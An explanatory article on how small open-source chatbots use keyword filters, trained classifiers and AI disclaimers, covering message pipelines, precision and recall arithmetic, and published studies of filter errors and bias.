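# Content filters and AI disclaimers in small open-source chatbots

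## The parts of a small chatbot and where its safeguards sit

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, usually in text. A small open-source chatbot has code or model weights that anyone can copy and change, and a single person or a small team runs it on modest hardware, with no moderation staff. Its builders usually add two kinds of safeguard, a filter and an on-screen notice. A filter is any component that decides whether a message may pass. The notice normally contains an AI disclosure, which is a statement that the user is talking to an automated system, and often an accuracy warning, which is a statement that the answers may be wrong or are not professional advice.

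Starting such a project takes little money. Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and run small programs built on them, held more than 3 million public models and 1.5 million hosted apps at the start of December 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Many of these have nothing to do with chat, but the language models among them no longer need a data centre. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 21 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. In November 2026 the company Thinking Machines released an open model that runs on a laptop (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Someone with a decent computer can now run the whole system at home, with no company, and therefore no company safety team, between them and their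 users.

"Open-source" is an imprecise label for a chatbot because each of its parts can be public or private on its own. The application code is the program that receives text, stores the conversation, calls the language model and displays the page. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says they overlay the model's architecture to produce an output from an input. The filter is a separate part, often written by a different author. A hobbyist may publish the code of a chat program that calls a closed commercial model, and a laboratory may publish weights without a chat program or filter.

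The Initiative's definition of full openness also requires detailed information about the training data, which hardly any developers supply. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied it. An operator (whoever runs a chatbot for users, who may not have published its code) therefore has no full account of what a downloaded model was trained on, and has to test it to learn how it behaves.

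### One message from start to finish

The path of a message is short:

user's text → input check → language model → output check → reply on the screen

Open WebUI, an open-source chat application, follows this pattern closely. When a user sends a message, the application passes it to a function named "inlet", where a filter can block the message, rewrite it or let it through unchanged. The application then sends the text to the language model, normally with the operator's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. A second function, "outlet", processes the model's reply on its way to the user.

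Neither function contains a filter until someone installs one, and volunteers have written several. *Moderation Filter*, by justinh-rahb, is a short, permissively licensed program that sends the last user message to an outside moderation service. Open WebUI's *Message bad words Filter* is simpler. It checks the user's message against a word list (words or phrases that trigger the filter) and can replace any matches with asterisks before the model receives the message. The default list has two entries, so the operator has to supply the rest. Because both filters are separate from the application and the model, they are easy to add, but anyone who copies the code can easily leave them out.

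Where a check sits determines what information it can use. An input check runs before the model replies, so it can use only the user's words. This saves computation when a message is blocked, but the check must classify the message before it is clear how the exchange will continue. For example, a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller might come from a worried parent or from somebody in danger, and the model's reply might be excellent or reckless.

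An output check examines the text the user is about to read, which is usually what the operator cares about most. It takes more computation than an input check because the model must generate a reply first. If the check receives only the reply, it cannot distinguish a harmless "Yes, that would be enough" about flour from an alarming one about pills. This limitation was common when *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the methods of the time. Many detectors examined a single turn of dialogue because they had been trained on single turns, although a builder can give a detector several turns at once.

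Many chat programs display a reply while the model is still generating it, so a check on the finished text comes too late for the words already on the screen. Open WebUI has a third function, "stream", that processes the reply as it arrives, but only one fragment at a time. Wherever a check sits, its only information about the user's age, state of mind or intentions is what the user has typed.

The application displays the AI disclaimer separately from the path that messages follow, whatever those messages contain. The disclaimer therefore needs almost no computing power and can't misjudge a message, but it can't block one either. It works only if people read it and act on it. In some places, the law requires the operator to show one.

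### A small project with a word filter

Two chatbots on a game's server on Discord, a group-chat service, show how these parts fit together. Sun, Wang and colleagues turned two characters from an unfinished shooting game into chatbots, "David" in November 2022 and "Catherine" in February 2023 (*Fictional Worlds, Real Connections*, 2023). Each day the character posted an instalment of its story, players voted on what it should do next, and anyone could talk to it in a chat channel. The project was small but not fully open, because its language model was GPT-3, a closed model that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

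The safeguard was a simple module that checked both the players' messages and the characters' replies against a list of keywords to remove offensive text. For Catherine, the team added a second module that compared each message with a set of expected questions. When it found a match, it returned a reply the team had written in advance, without sending the message to GPT-3. Otherwise, the program built a prompt from the character's background, the current state of the story and the last five rounds of conversation, and sent it to the model.

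David's channel carried 31,278 messages in six days, with 1,049 players, and Catherine's carried 20,767 in four days, with 907. Each channel averaged roughly 5,200 messages a day, on a server with 100 to 200 regular members. Sun and colleagues studied whether storytelling made the characters more engaging, and they give no error rates for the keyword list. The project is therefore evidence that small teams use such filters, but it doesn't show whether the filters work.

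It did produce a failure of another kind. Players asked David who ran the company he had fled from, and GPT-3 made up a name, Gustav Weiz. As more players asked about Weiz, the model supplied more details, and the writers eventually put him into the official story. No keyword list would have caught this, because nothing about it was offensive. An invented villain can improve a game, but a chatbot that invents a drug dosage just as fluently could harm someone, and a filter aimed at offensive language would miss that too. The accuracy warning exists for errors like these, but it relies on the user to be careful.

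### What filters look for, and what the model already refuses

A filter needs a policy, the written list of content categories that it is meant to catch. Published policies vary a good deal in length. In their survey of filters for open models, François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, list thirteen categories for Meta's Llama Guard 3, running from violent crimes to elections, while Google's ShieldGemma has sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. For a small chatbot, most of the concern falls under four headings:

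- Hate and harassment: abuse of a group, or of a particular person, including the user.
- Sexual content. Some operators permit it between adults and others don't. Sexual material involving children is illegal in many countries and belongs in a category of its own.
- Self-harm, where the author of the message may be the person at risk, so that silently blocking it can be the wrong response.
- Dangerous advice or instructions, a broad group that takes in bad medical guidance as well as help with weapons.

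The right list of blocked content depends on the chatbot. A horror role-playing game has to allow violence that a homework helper can reasonably block. François and colleagues likewise describe content policies as specific to a system and its uses.

The best-known failure in this area, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is older than any of these tools. Tay imitated a teenager and learned from the people it talked to. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and some users fed it racist and sexist material. Tay repeated some of it and produced more of its own, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised two days after the launch for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay did have a limited safeguard, a set of fixed, bland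 answers on certain sensitive news topics, but the offensive tweets were about other subjects. It posted more than 96,000 tweets before it was taken offline, or about 100 a minute. Nobody could have read them all before they went out, so any check on that output would have had to be automatic.

Developers now train language models to refuse many harmful requests, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Users may not be able to distinguish a trained refusal from a filter's response, since both end in some version of "I can't help with that". The model's weights produce a trained refusal in the same way as any other sentence, so the operator has no separate decision to log and no setting to adjust. A filter makes its decision outside the model, so the operator can log it, count the mistakes, and adjust the word list or strictness without changing the model.

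Xu and colleagues tried both a built-in safeguard and a separate safety layer on the same chatbot. For the built-in version, which they describe as "baked-in", they used a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to score texts for harm) to find unsafe exchanges in the training data, then replaced the target reply in each with a safe one. The finished chatbot ran without the classifier. They also saw advantages in the separate layer, chiefly that an improvement to the classifier carries over to any chatbot that uses it. But a second model takes up memory, makes the project harder to share and deploy, and gives no protection once someone removes it. On a laptop where a language model already fills most of the memory, the extra memory use alone may rule out a separate layer.

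A chatbot may still need filters even if its model has been trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI warns that developers who use its open models will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections around its own products. The downloaded model includes the trained refusals but not the checks that OpenAI runs on its own servers. Someone who has only used the commercial version can easily miss this difference.

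### Counting a filter's mistakes

Every filter flags some harmless messages (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). Too many false positives make the conversation tiresome, and a filter with too many false negatives gives little protection. How many is too many is easier to judge with a specific example.

A hypothetical hobby chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. This is about twice the traffic of the storytelling channels, so it would be plausible for a busy community. The 1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real chatbot's share could be much higher or lower. The chatbot's filter, also hypothetical, flags 80 of the 100 harmful messages and mistakenly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

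| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and here the result is much worse: 80 out of 575, or about 14%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

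F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This filter's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a filter with good recall but poor precision still gets a low score.

When harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, about six in seven of the messages flagged by a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate are harmless, because 5% of the harmless messages is far more than 80% of the harmful ones. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same filter would flag 80 of the first and 5 of the second, for a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. Published precision and F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform in a particular chatbot unless the test set had a similar share of harmful messages. Recall and the false-positive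 rate are better guides, provided that the messages are of a similar kind.

Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter judges correctly, is misleading here. The imaginary filter gets 94.85% of the day's messages right, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 99%.

The operator also has to decide what to do with the 575 flagged messages. Reading each one for ten seconds would take more than an hour and a half every day, and most of the messages would have nothing wrong with them.

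## Keyword filters: how they match words and where they fail

A word list is the simplest filter a small project can install. The code fits on a page and runs on almost any machine. Most of the work is deciding what counts as a match and which words to list. Even a perfect match shows only that a word is present, not whether the writer was threatening someone, quoting a novel or asking a gardening question.

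### From message to match

A typical filter works in five steps:

1. Normalise the text. The program converts capitals to lower case and puts accented letters into one standard encoding, since a computer can store the "é" in "café" as one character or as two.
2. Split the text into words, which in English mostly means cutting it at spaces and punctuation.
3. Reduce each word to its dictionary form, so that "knives" becomes "knife". This step is called lemmatisation, and simpler filters skip it.
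4. Look up each word, and each short run of words, in the list.
5. If anything matches, block the message or mask the matching words with asterisks.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a filter of this kind in a current open release, a set of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. The filter lemmatises the words of a prompt with WordNetLemmatizer, compares them with a fixed list of explicitly unsafe words, and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a match. The remaining prompts go to a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a message breaks a content policy, which handles prompts whose meaning is harder to work out.

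Some filters don't split the text into words and instead search for each entry anywhere, even inside longer words. This method, called substring matching, causes the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Milder entries cause it too. The entry "hell" matches "hello", "shell" and "Michelle", and a filter that masks its matches would turn "hello" into "****o".

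The usual fix is to require a word boundary on each side of the match. Programmers often write this as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. For example, `\bhell\b` matches "hell" only as a complete word, so it doesn't match "Michelle". But the boundaries also stop `\bkill\b` from matching "killed" or "killing". Lemmatisation solves this by converting those forms to "kill" before the lookup.

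Here is how the three methods treat three harmless messages when the list contains "kill":

| Message | Substring | Whole word | Whole word after lemmatisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What skills does a nurse need? | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Frost killed my tomatoes. | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Matching on word boundaries fixes the first message. Lemmatisation helps the filter catch real threats in the past tense, but it also makes the filter flag the gardener's message. None of the methods can help with the frozen program, because the word really is "kill". A school chatbot would often meet this problem. The examples of safe questions in *EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) include one about "Killer T cells", which are part of the immune system, and one about stopping "zombie" processes on a computer.

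Lemmatisers also have settings that are easy to get wrong. By default, WordNetLemmatizer treats every word as a noun, so it converts "knives" to "knife" but leaves "killed" unchanged unless the programmer specifies that it is a verb. A builder who tests the filter only on plurals will miss this problem.

An entry can also be a phrase. The filter then looks up every run of two or three words as well as every single word, so a ten-word message needs 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 lookups. With a suitable data structure, each lookup takes about the same time whether the list has a hundred entries or a hundred thousand. Phrases are more selective than single words. "Hate" appears in complaints about homework, for example, while "I hate you" has a narrower range of uses, though it also appears in song lyrics.

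Regular expressions can be even more selective. For example, a pattern can flag "useless" only when it appears shortly after "you are" or "you're", so it catches "you're useless" but allows "this umbrella is useless".

### Careful patterns on real chatbot traffic

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used keyword filters to search about 1.5 million English messages that people sent to 25 language models in 2023. They wrote 7 to 16 patterns for each of eight kinds of hostile or coercive language aimed at a chatbot. Because long messages often contain pasted text, a match in a message of more than 800 characters counted in most categories only if it fell within the first 400 or last 200 characters. This rule removed between a fifth and a quarter of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion.

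The patterns flagged 2.12% of the messages. A language model then judged a sample of the flags and found 37.6% of them correct. The results varied enormously by category:

| Category | Flags judged correct |
|---|---|
| Sexual coercion | 73.1% |
| Threats | 49.3% |
| Insults | 30.0% |
| Profanity | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 1.3% |

The last figure is one correct flag out of 76. A flag counted as correct only if the user was being hostile to the chatbot in their own voice, so swearing in a story, a quotation or a passage for translation counted as a mistake. An operator who wanted no swearing at all would score the profanity patterns much higher, but one who treated profanity as a sign of abuse would be wrong about nine times in ten. One of the researchers labelled some of the profanity flags without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on 90.9% of them.

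Zeng and colleagues also checked 29 messages that neither their patterns nor a separate moderation classifier had flagged, and found four that should have been. The sample is far too small to give a reliable miss rate.

### Scoring words from labelled messages

The patterns in that study came mostly from people's judgement about which phrases sound hostile. An operator with labelled messages can count instead. Fei and colleagues, who built a safety system for school chatbots, started with about 20,000 candidate keywords and needed to know which of them were dangerous enough to block on sight. They gave each one a score, a smoothed odds ratio, that compares how common the term is in harmful and harmless messages:

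S(w) = [(harmful with w + α) ÷ (harmful without w + α)] ÷ [(harmless with w + α) ÷ (harmless without w + α)]

Each phrase in the formula is a message count, and α is a small constant, usually 1. A score of 1 means the term is equally common in both groups, and a higher score means it is more common in the harmful group.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages (all the counts here are invented), and "stab" appears in 60 of the harmful ones and 4 of the harmless ones. With α = 1:

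S(stab) = (61 ÷ 941) ÷ (5 ÷ 997) = 0.0648 ÷ 0.00502 ≈ 12.9

The same calculation for three other terms gives:

| Term | Harmful messages with it | Harmless messages with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stab | 60 | 4 | 12.9 |
| hate speech | 40 | 6 | 6.1 |
| a rare insult | 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| homework | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |

Smoothing with α keeps the rare insult from getting an infinite score. The term appears in only three messages, none of them harmless, so the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Adding 1 to each count brings the score down to 4.0, below the scores of terms with much more evidence.

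A term with a high score can still be a bad choice for the blocklist, because the score compares two groups of messages without accounting for how large each group is in real use. In the earlier example, a chatbot receives 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless messages a day. At the rates above, "stab" would appear in 6 harmful messages and about 40 harmless ones, and "hate speech" would appear in 4 harmful messages and about 59 harmless ones. Blocking every message that contains either term would therefore block mostly harmless messages.

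In a school the problem is worse, because the curriculum includes subjects that the list is meant to catch. Fei and colleagues found that "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" can all score highly, though they also appear in ordinary lessons on civics, law and health. One of their examples is "What is the difference between free speech and hate speech?", a question a teacher would welcome. A formula based on a general collection of harmful and harmless text can't account for this, because the collection doesn't show what the school teaches. Somebody who knows the setting has to review the highest-ranked terms and remove some or give them less weight.

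The researchers tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranking, and the top 5%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 terms, gave the best F1 score. Experts then removed noisy terms and added some that the ranking had missed, with help from feedback on the running system. The final list had 350 terms. The published tests measure this list together with a trained classifier that runs after it, so they don't show how well the 350 terms would work alone.

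### Banned phrases, pruned against safe conversations

A hobbyist is unlikely to have a panel of experts. In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) automated most of the pruning for a medical chatbot. They designed FLAME, a list of banned one- to three-word phrases, mainly to check the chatbot's replies.

They built the list as follows:

1. They chose topics to keep out of the conversation. These included violence and extremism, and also politics, cooking, programming and the occult, which have no place in a medical consultation.
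2. They had a language model without moderation write many messages on each topic.
3. They reduced the words of those messages to their dictionary forms and collected every run of one, two or three words.
4. They discarded phrases that were rare or very short.
5. They ran the remaining phrases over 20,000 messages known to be safe, and deleted every phrase that caused a false alarm.

The fifth step automates much of what the experts did for the school list. "Drug" and "alcohol" would appear constantly both in messages about drug trafficking or drinking and in conversations with a doctor. If the safe messages come from medical conversations, the pruning removes such words and leaves longer phrases that occur only in the unwanted context. FLAME removes a phrase that appears in even one safe message, however often it appears in harmful ones. This is much stricter than the odds ratio, which lets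 a term keep a high score despite a few harmless uses. The rule reduces recall somewhat, and it protects ordinary users only to the extent that the safe messages resemble what they write.

The finished list has about 100,000 phrases. Building it takes a few hours on one ordinary processor and requires access to a language model, but no graphics card. Checking a message takes 2 to 5 milliseconds on a tenth of a processor core and uses 100 MB of memory, so the filter could run beside a language model on a laptop without noticeably slowing it down.

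On a test set of 9,178 messages, 54% of them on banned topics, FLAME had a precision of 98.7%, a recall of 90.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.38%, which is very good for a list. But at the 1% share of harmful messages used earlier, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 91 correct flags and 137 false alarms per 10,000 messages, for a precision of about 40%. Recall may also be lower on other chatbots. Bakulin and colleagues report that FLAME's performance depends strongly on whether it is checking the same model that wrote the messages used to build the list, and they recommend building a separate list for each model. That requires an unmoderated version of the model, which isn't always available.

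They also noticed that people experience conversations, and a single wrongly blocked message can spoil a whole one. If every check has the same false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in t checks is:

P = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^t

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, five checks give a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking the user's messages as well as the replies doubles the number of checks and raises the chance to nearly 10%. The real chatbot did better than the formula predicts, with the share of sessions containing a false alarm about 1.8 times the per-message rate. Bakulin and colleagues attribute this to the large share of safe conversation in real use. More checks still raise the chance of a false alarm, so a small project has reason to hesitate before running the same list on both sides of the conversation.

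### Offensive sentences made of permitted words

FLAME got its good recall from a list built for a particular model and set of topics. General lists of offensive words do much worse, as Xu and colleagues found in their 2020 chatbot experiments.

Their chatbot wrote each reply by building several candidate sentences a piece at a time and keeping the most promising. The researchers blocked any candidate containing a listed word, so the model had to continue another way. They tried two lists, the default one from ParlAI, an open-source chatbot toolkit, and one from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). They then had the chatbot reply to 2,000 Reddit conversations and 2,000 politer ones from ConvAI2, a set of conversations by paid volunteers, and used a trained classifier to count the offensive replies.

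| | Offensive replies, Reddit | Offensive replies, ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| ParlAI list | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| CMU list | 7.9% | 1.7% |

Both lists worked as intended. Before blocking, 1.7% of the replies to Reddit conversations contained a listed word, and afterwards none did. But the classifier had labeled 10.0% of those replies offensive, so most of the offensive ones had never contained a listed word. The classifier makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for those mistakes to explain all of it.

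One of the unfiltered chatbot's replies in the same paper shows how this happens. A user had been making fun of old people, and the chatbot answered, "Old people are gross, I agree." The insult comes from combining ordinary words, and a list that blocked "old", "people" or "gross" would also block many harmless sentences. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model was composing unsafe replies entirely from safe words, and did not pursue the method further.

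In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the live-streaming site Twitch's tool for moderating the chat beside a video. AutoMod uses machine learning, so it isn't formally a word list. The researchers opened streaming channels that nobody else could see, then used one program to post messages and others to record which appeared in the chat and which AutoMod held back. They sent over 107,000 comments from four collections of labelled text, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

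| Collection | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real online comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to be hard for classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| IHC (real implicit hate) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On the worst collection, AutoMod let through 94% of the hateful messages. It did just as badly on DynaHate, where it flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, so a flag didn't help tell them apart.

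The researchers suspected that AutoMod was reacting mainly to slurs. To test this, they took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the targeted group's ordinary name with a slur for that group, changing nothing else. All 110 were then blocked because of the slur, since their hateful meaning alone had not been enough. The result may slightly overstate AutoMod's own performance, because Twitch's system seems to have removed some messages with particular slurs at an earlier stage, before AutoMod saw them.

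The reverse test measured how often AutoMod blocked acceptable uses of sensitive words, which Twitch's rules explicitly allow in an empowering or affectionate sense. The researchers picked 20 sensitive expressions that weren't slurs and had a language model put them into educational or supportive sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because every sentence was written around a sensitive expression, 89.5% is closer to the error rate for a support group or a sex-education chatbot, where such expressions come up often, than to the rate for everyday chat.

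Surrounding messages also had no effect on what AutoMod blocked. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers posted them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is a reason for owners of small chatbots to judge a filter by testing its behaviour rather than by its label. A trained model that has learned to rely on slurs will share the weaknesses of a word list and be harder to inspect and repair.

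### Whose words the list removes

False positives affect some people more than others. The best evidence for this comes from a word list applied to a large part of the web.

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of web pages for training language models, including Google's T5. Its creators removed every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recovered and examined the removed pages.

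Only 31% of a sample of 100,000 discarded pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to be on a discarded page. The researchers read some of these pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

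They also estimated which variety of English each page was in and how many pages of each variety the list had removed:

| Variety of English | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The labels come from a statistical model trained on tweets and US census data, so they describe styles of writing and can't identify the race of any particular author. Some of the labels must be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly seven to one. Part of the explanation is that the force of a word depends on who uses it and to whom. A keyword filter can't distinguish a reclaimed slur between friends from the same word used as an insult, because both are spelled the same way.

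The list also tended to remove longer pages. It discarded about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text and were on average more than three times as long as the pages that were kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and one match was enough to remove the whole page. For the same reason, a chatbot's long answers are more likely to match a keyword filter than its short ones.

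Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists to build collections from the web. Filtering chat is a different use, and the person interrupted can at least see the filter's mistakes. But an operator who copies the same list into a chatbot should expect the same pattern of mistakes, with some users triggering the filter several times as often as others because of how they normally talk.

### New slang and other languages

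A keyword filter can't match new insults until someone adds them to its list. Adding them is tedious but simple, while old words that take on new meanings are harder to handle.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, studied everyday English words that have acquired a hostile sense while keeping their harmless one. For example, "snowflake" is also a political insult, "ratchet" an insult to women, and "curry" an ethnic slur. A keyword filter must either block "snowflake" even in talk about the weather or let the insult through. Updating the word list more often doesn't solve this, because both meanings are in current use.

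The researchers merged nine existing lists of offensive words into 21,263 entries and filtered them down to 19 words with well-documented old and new senses. There are surely many more such words, because the procedure dropped words that were very common or very rare in the archives and relied on language models whose answers overlapped by only about 20% between runs. It also found no words that had moved from offensive to harmless, although some communities do reclaim slurs. The researchers attribute this to their historical source, a newspaper archive in which editors had kept out most offensive language.

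Trained filters also become less accurate over time. Franzese and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which hate-speech models lost 10 to 15% or more of their F1 score on messages from a different period. A keyword list is easier to update because an operator can add a word the same day without retraining anything.

A more basic gap is language coverage. Zeng and colleagues' patterns, the Twitch test and the 19 words all cover only English. An English list lets a threat in Polish through, and the operator's records don't show that the message was in a language the filter doesn't cover. The list can also flag harmless words in other languages, such as "fart", which means "speed" in Swedish.

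A keyword filter needs more than a translated word list to work in another language. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a filter that splits text at spaces needs a different tool for them. In languages such as Russian, a noun or verb can take many endings, and matching without lemmatisation misses most of them, so FLAME used a lemmatiser made for Russian. Someone who speaks the language also has to decide which words are offensive and which are merely rude. A small team without such a person could tell users which languages its filter covers.

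### What lists still do well

A word list is fast and uses little memory, so it can check every message even on a laptop without enough memory for a second model.

A keyword list is also easy to understand. When it blocks Michelle's introduction, the operator can see that the entry "hell" caused the block, correct the entry, and be certain that this mistake won't happen again. A classifier's score of 0.83 doesn't explain the block. In an open-source project, anyone can read the list, object to an entry and propose a change. The operator can also keep a file of harmless sentences that must always pass, including those about the nurse, the tomatoes and the frozen program, and run the filter on it after every edit. FLAME's pruning uses the same idea with 20,000 sentences.

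A keyword list is reliable when the operator cares about the exact words. Xu and colleagues' lists failed to make the chatbot polite, but they did stop it from using the listed words. Exact matching can completely prevent a chatbot from printing a particular slur, a moderator's real name or a private phone number, provided that the term always appears in the form on the list.

Given these strengths, keyword filters are best suited to a short list of terms that have no innocent use in the particular chatbot. In a similar design by Fei and colleagues, 350 terms can block a message immediately, while thousands of weaker keywords are considered only after a trained classifier has analysed the context.

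## Small trained classifiers

A keyword filter flags "How do I kill a frozen program?" because it contains "kill". A classifier, which learns from labelled examples, can take the surrounding words into account when it scores a message. If enough harmless examples contain "kill" together with "program", "process" or "weeds", the classifier learns to give such messages lower scores. The operator chooses a threshold, and the chatbot treats any message that scores above it as harmful.

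Many classifiers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor beside the chatbot's model. But they depend heavily on their labelled examples, and most of their known failures come from those examples.

### From text to score

A classifier works with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. The older method, called TF-IDF, needs less computation. It counts features, such as single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, and gives more weight to those that are rare in general. One version in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) has 200,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any given message. The word pairs preserve only a little of the word order.

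An encoder is a neural network that processes the whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers. Each word's contribution depends on the words around it, so the encoder represents "kill" differently in "kill the process" and "kill my brother". *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that turns any message into 384 numbers. The encoder's developers had already trained it on general text, and messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the classifier built on top of it doesn't have to learn English from the labelled examples.

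In the simplest classifier, logistic regression, each number x has a learned weight w. The weight is positive if a high x tends to go with harmful messages and negative if it tends to go with harmless ones. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and puts the total through the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

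z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05.

To cover several kinds of harm, the classifier has a separate set of weights for each category and applies the sigmoid to each total. With invented numbers, "Shut up, idiot, or I'll come and find you" might come out like this:

| Category | Total (z) | Score (p) |
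|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Threat | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Sexual content | −4.0 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the message counts as both an insult and a threat. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a high score in one category doesn't lower the others. The classifier also doesn't need a "safe" output, because a message passes if every score is below its category's threshold.

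### Learning from labelled examples

Training sets the weights. For each example, the program compares the score p with the label y, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a harmful message, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more examples.

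This works badly for rare categories. Self-harm was the rarest in the collection da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, with about 1,300 prompts out of roughly 97,000. A classifier that gave every prompt a self-harm score of 0.013 would never identify anyone at risk, but its average loss in that category would be about 0.07, a tenth of the loss from scoring every prompt 0.5. Training can settle close to this useless answer because prompts without self-harm far outnumber the others.

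Class weighting counters this by multiplying the loss on the rare positive examples. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. For self-harm the ratio is about 74 to 1, so the weight is about 8.6. Using the full ratio could have let one rare category dominate training.

They also trained one of their cheapest models, a network with about 4 million parameters, without the weights:

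| | With class weights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 over seven categories | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| F1 for self-harm | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |

The unweighted model produced fewer false positives because it flagged less of everything, so the drop isn't an improvement. Each column comes from a single training run, but the differences are much too large to be sampling error. An operator whose new classifier flags little should check the rare categories first.

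### Copying a guard model onto an ordinary processor

Labeling the training data is the most laborious part of building a classifier. Few hobbyists could label tens of thousands of messages by hand, and reading that much abuse is unpleasant. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, labels the messages, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce those labels.

In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues published a distillation recipe for machines without a graphics card. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which is too slow for comfortable use on an ordinary processor. They proceeded as follows:

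1. They converted prompts from public collections into one format and separated those with licences that allow commercial use from the rest.
2. They set aside test prompts and deleted any copies of them from the training data.
3. They had the teacher label about 97,000 training prompts, each as safe or as one of several kinds of harm. This took about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.
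4. They corrected two of the teacher's blind spots. It often missed personal information, and it passed some prompts from two collections in which every prompt is harmful.
5. They trained students of several kinds on the labels, from word-frequency regression to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters.
6. They tested the teacher and the students on 6,361 other prompts.

The labels for the last step came from the test collections. If the teacher had supplied them, the students' scores would have measured only how well they imitated the teacher.

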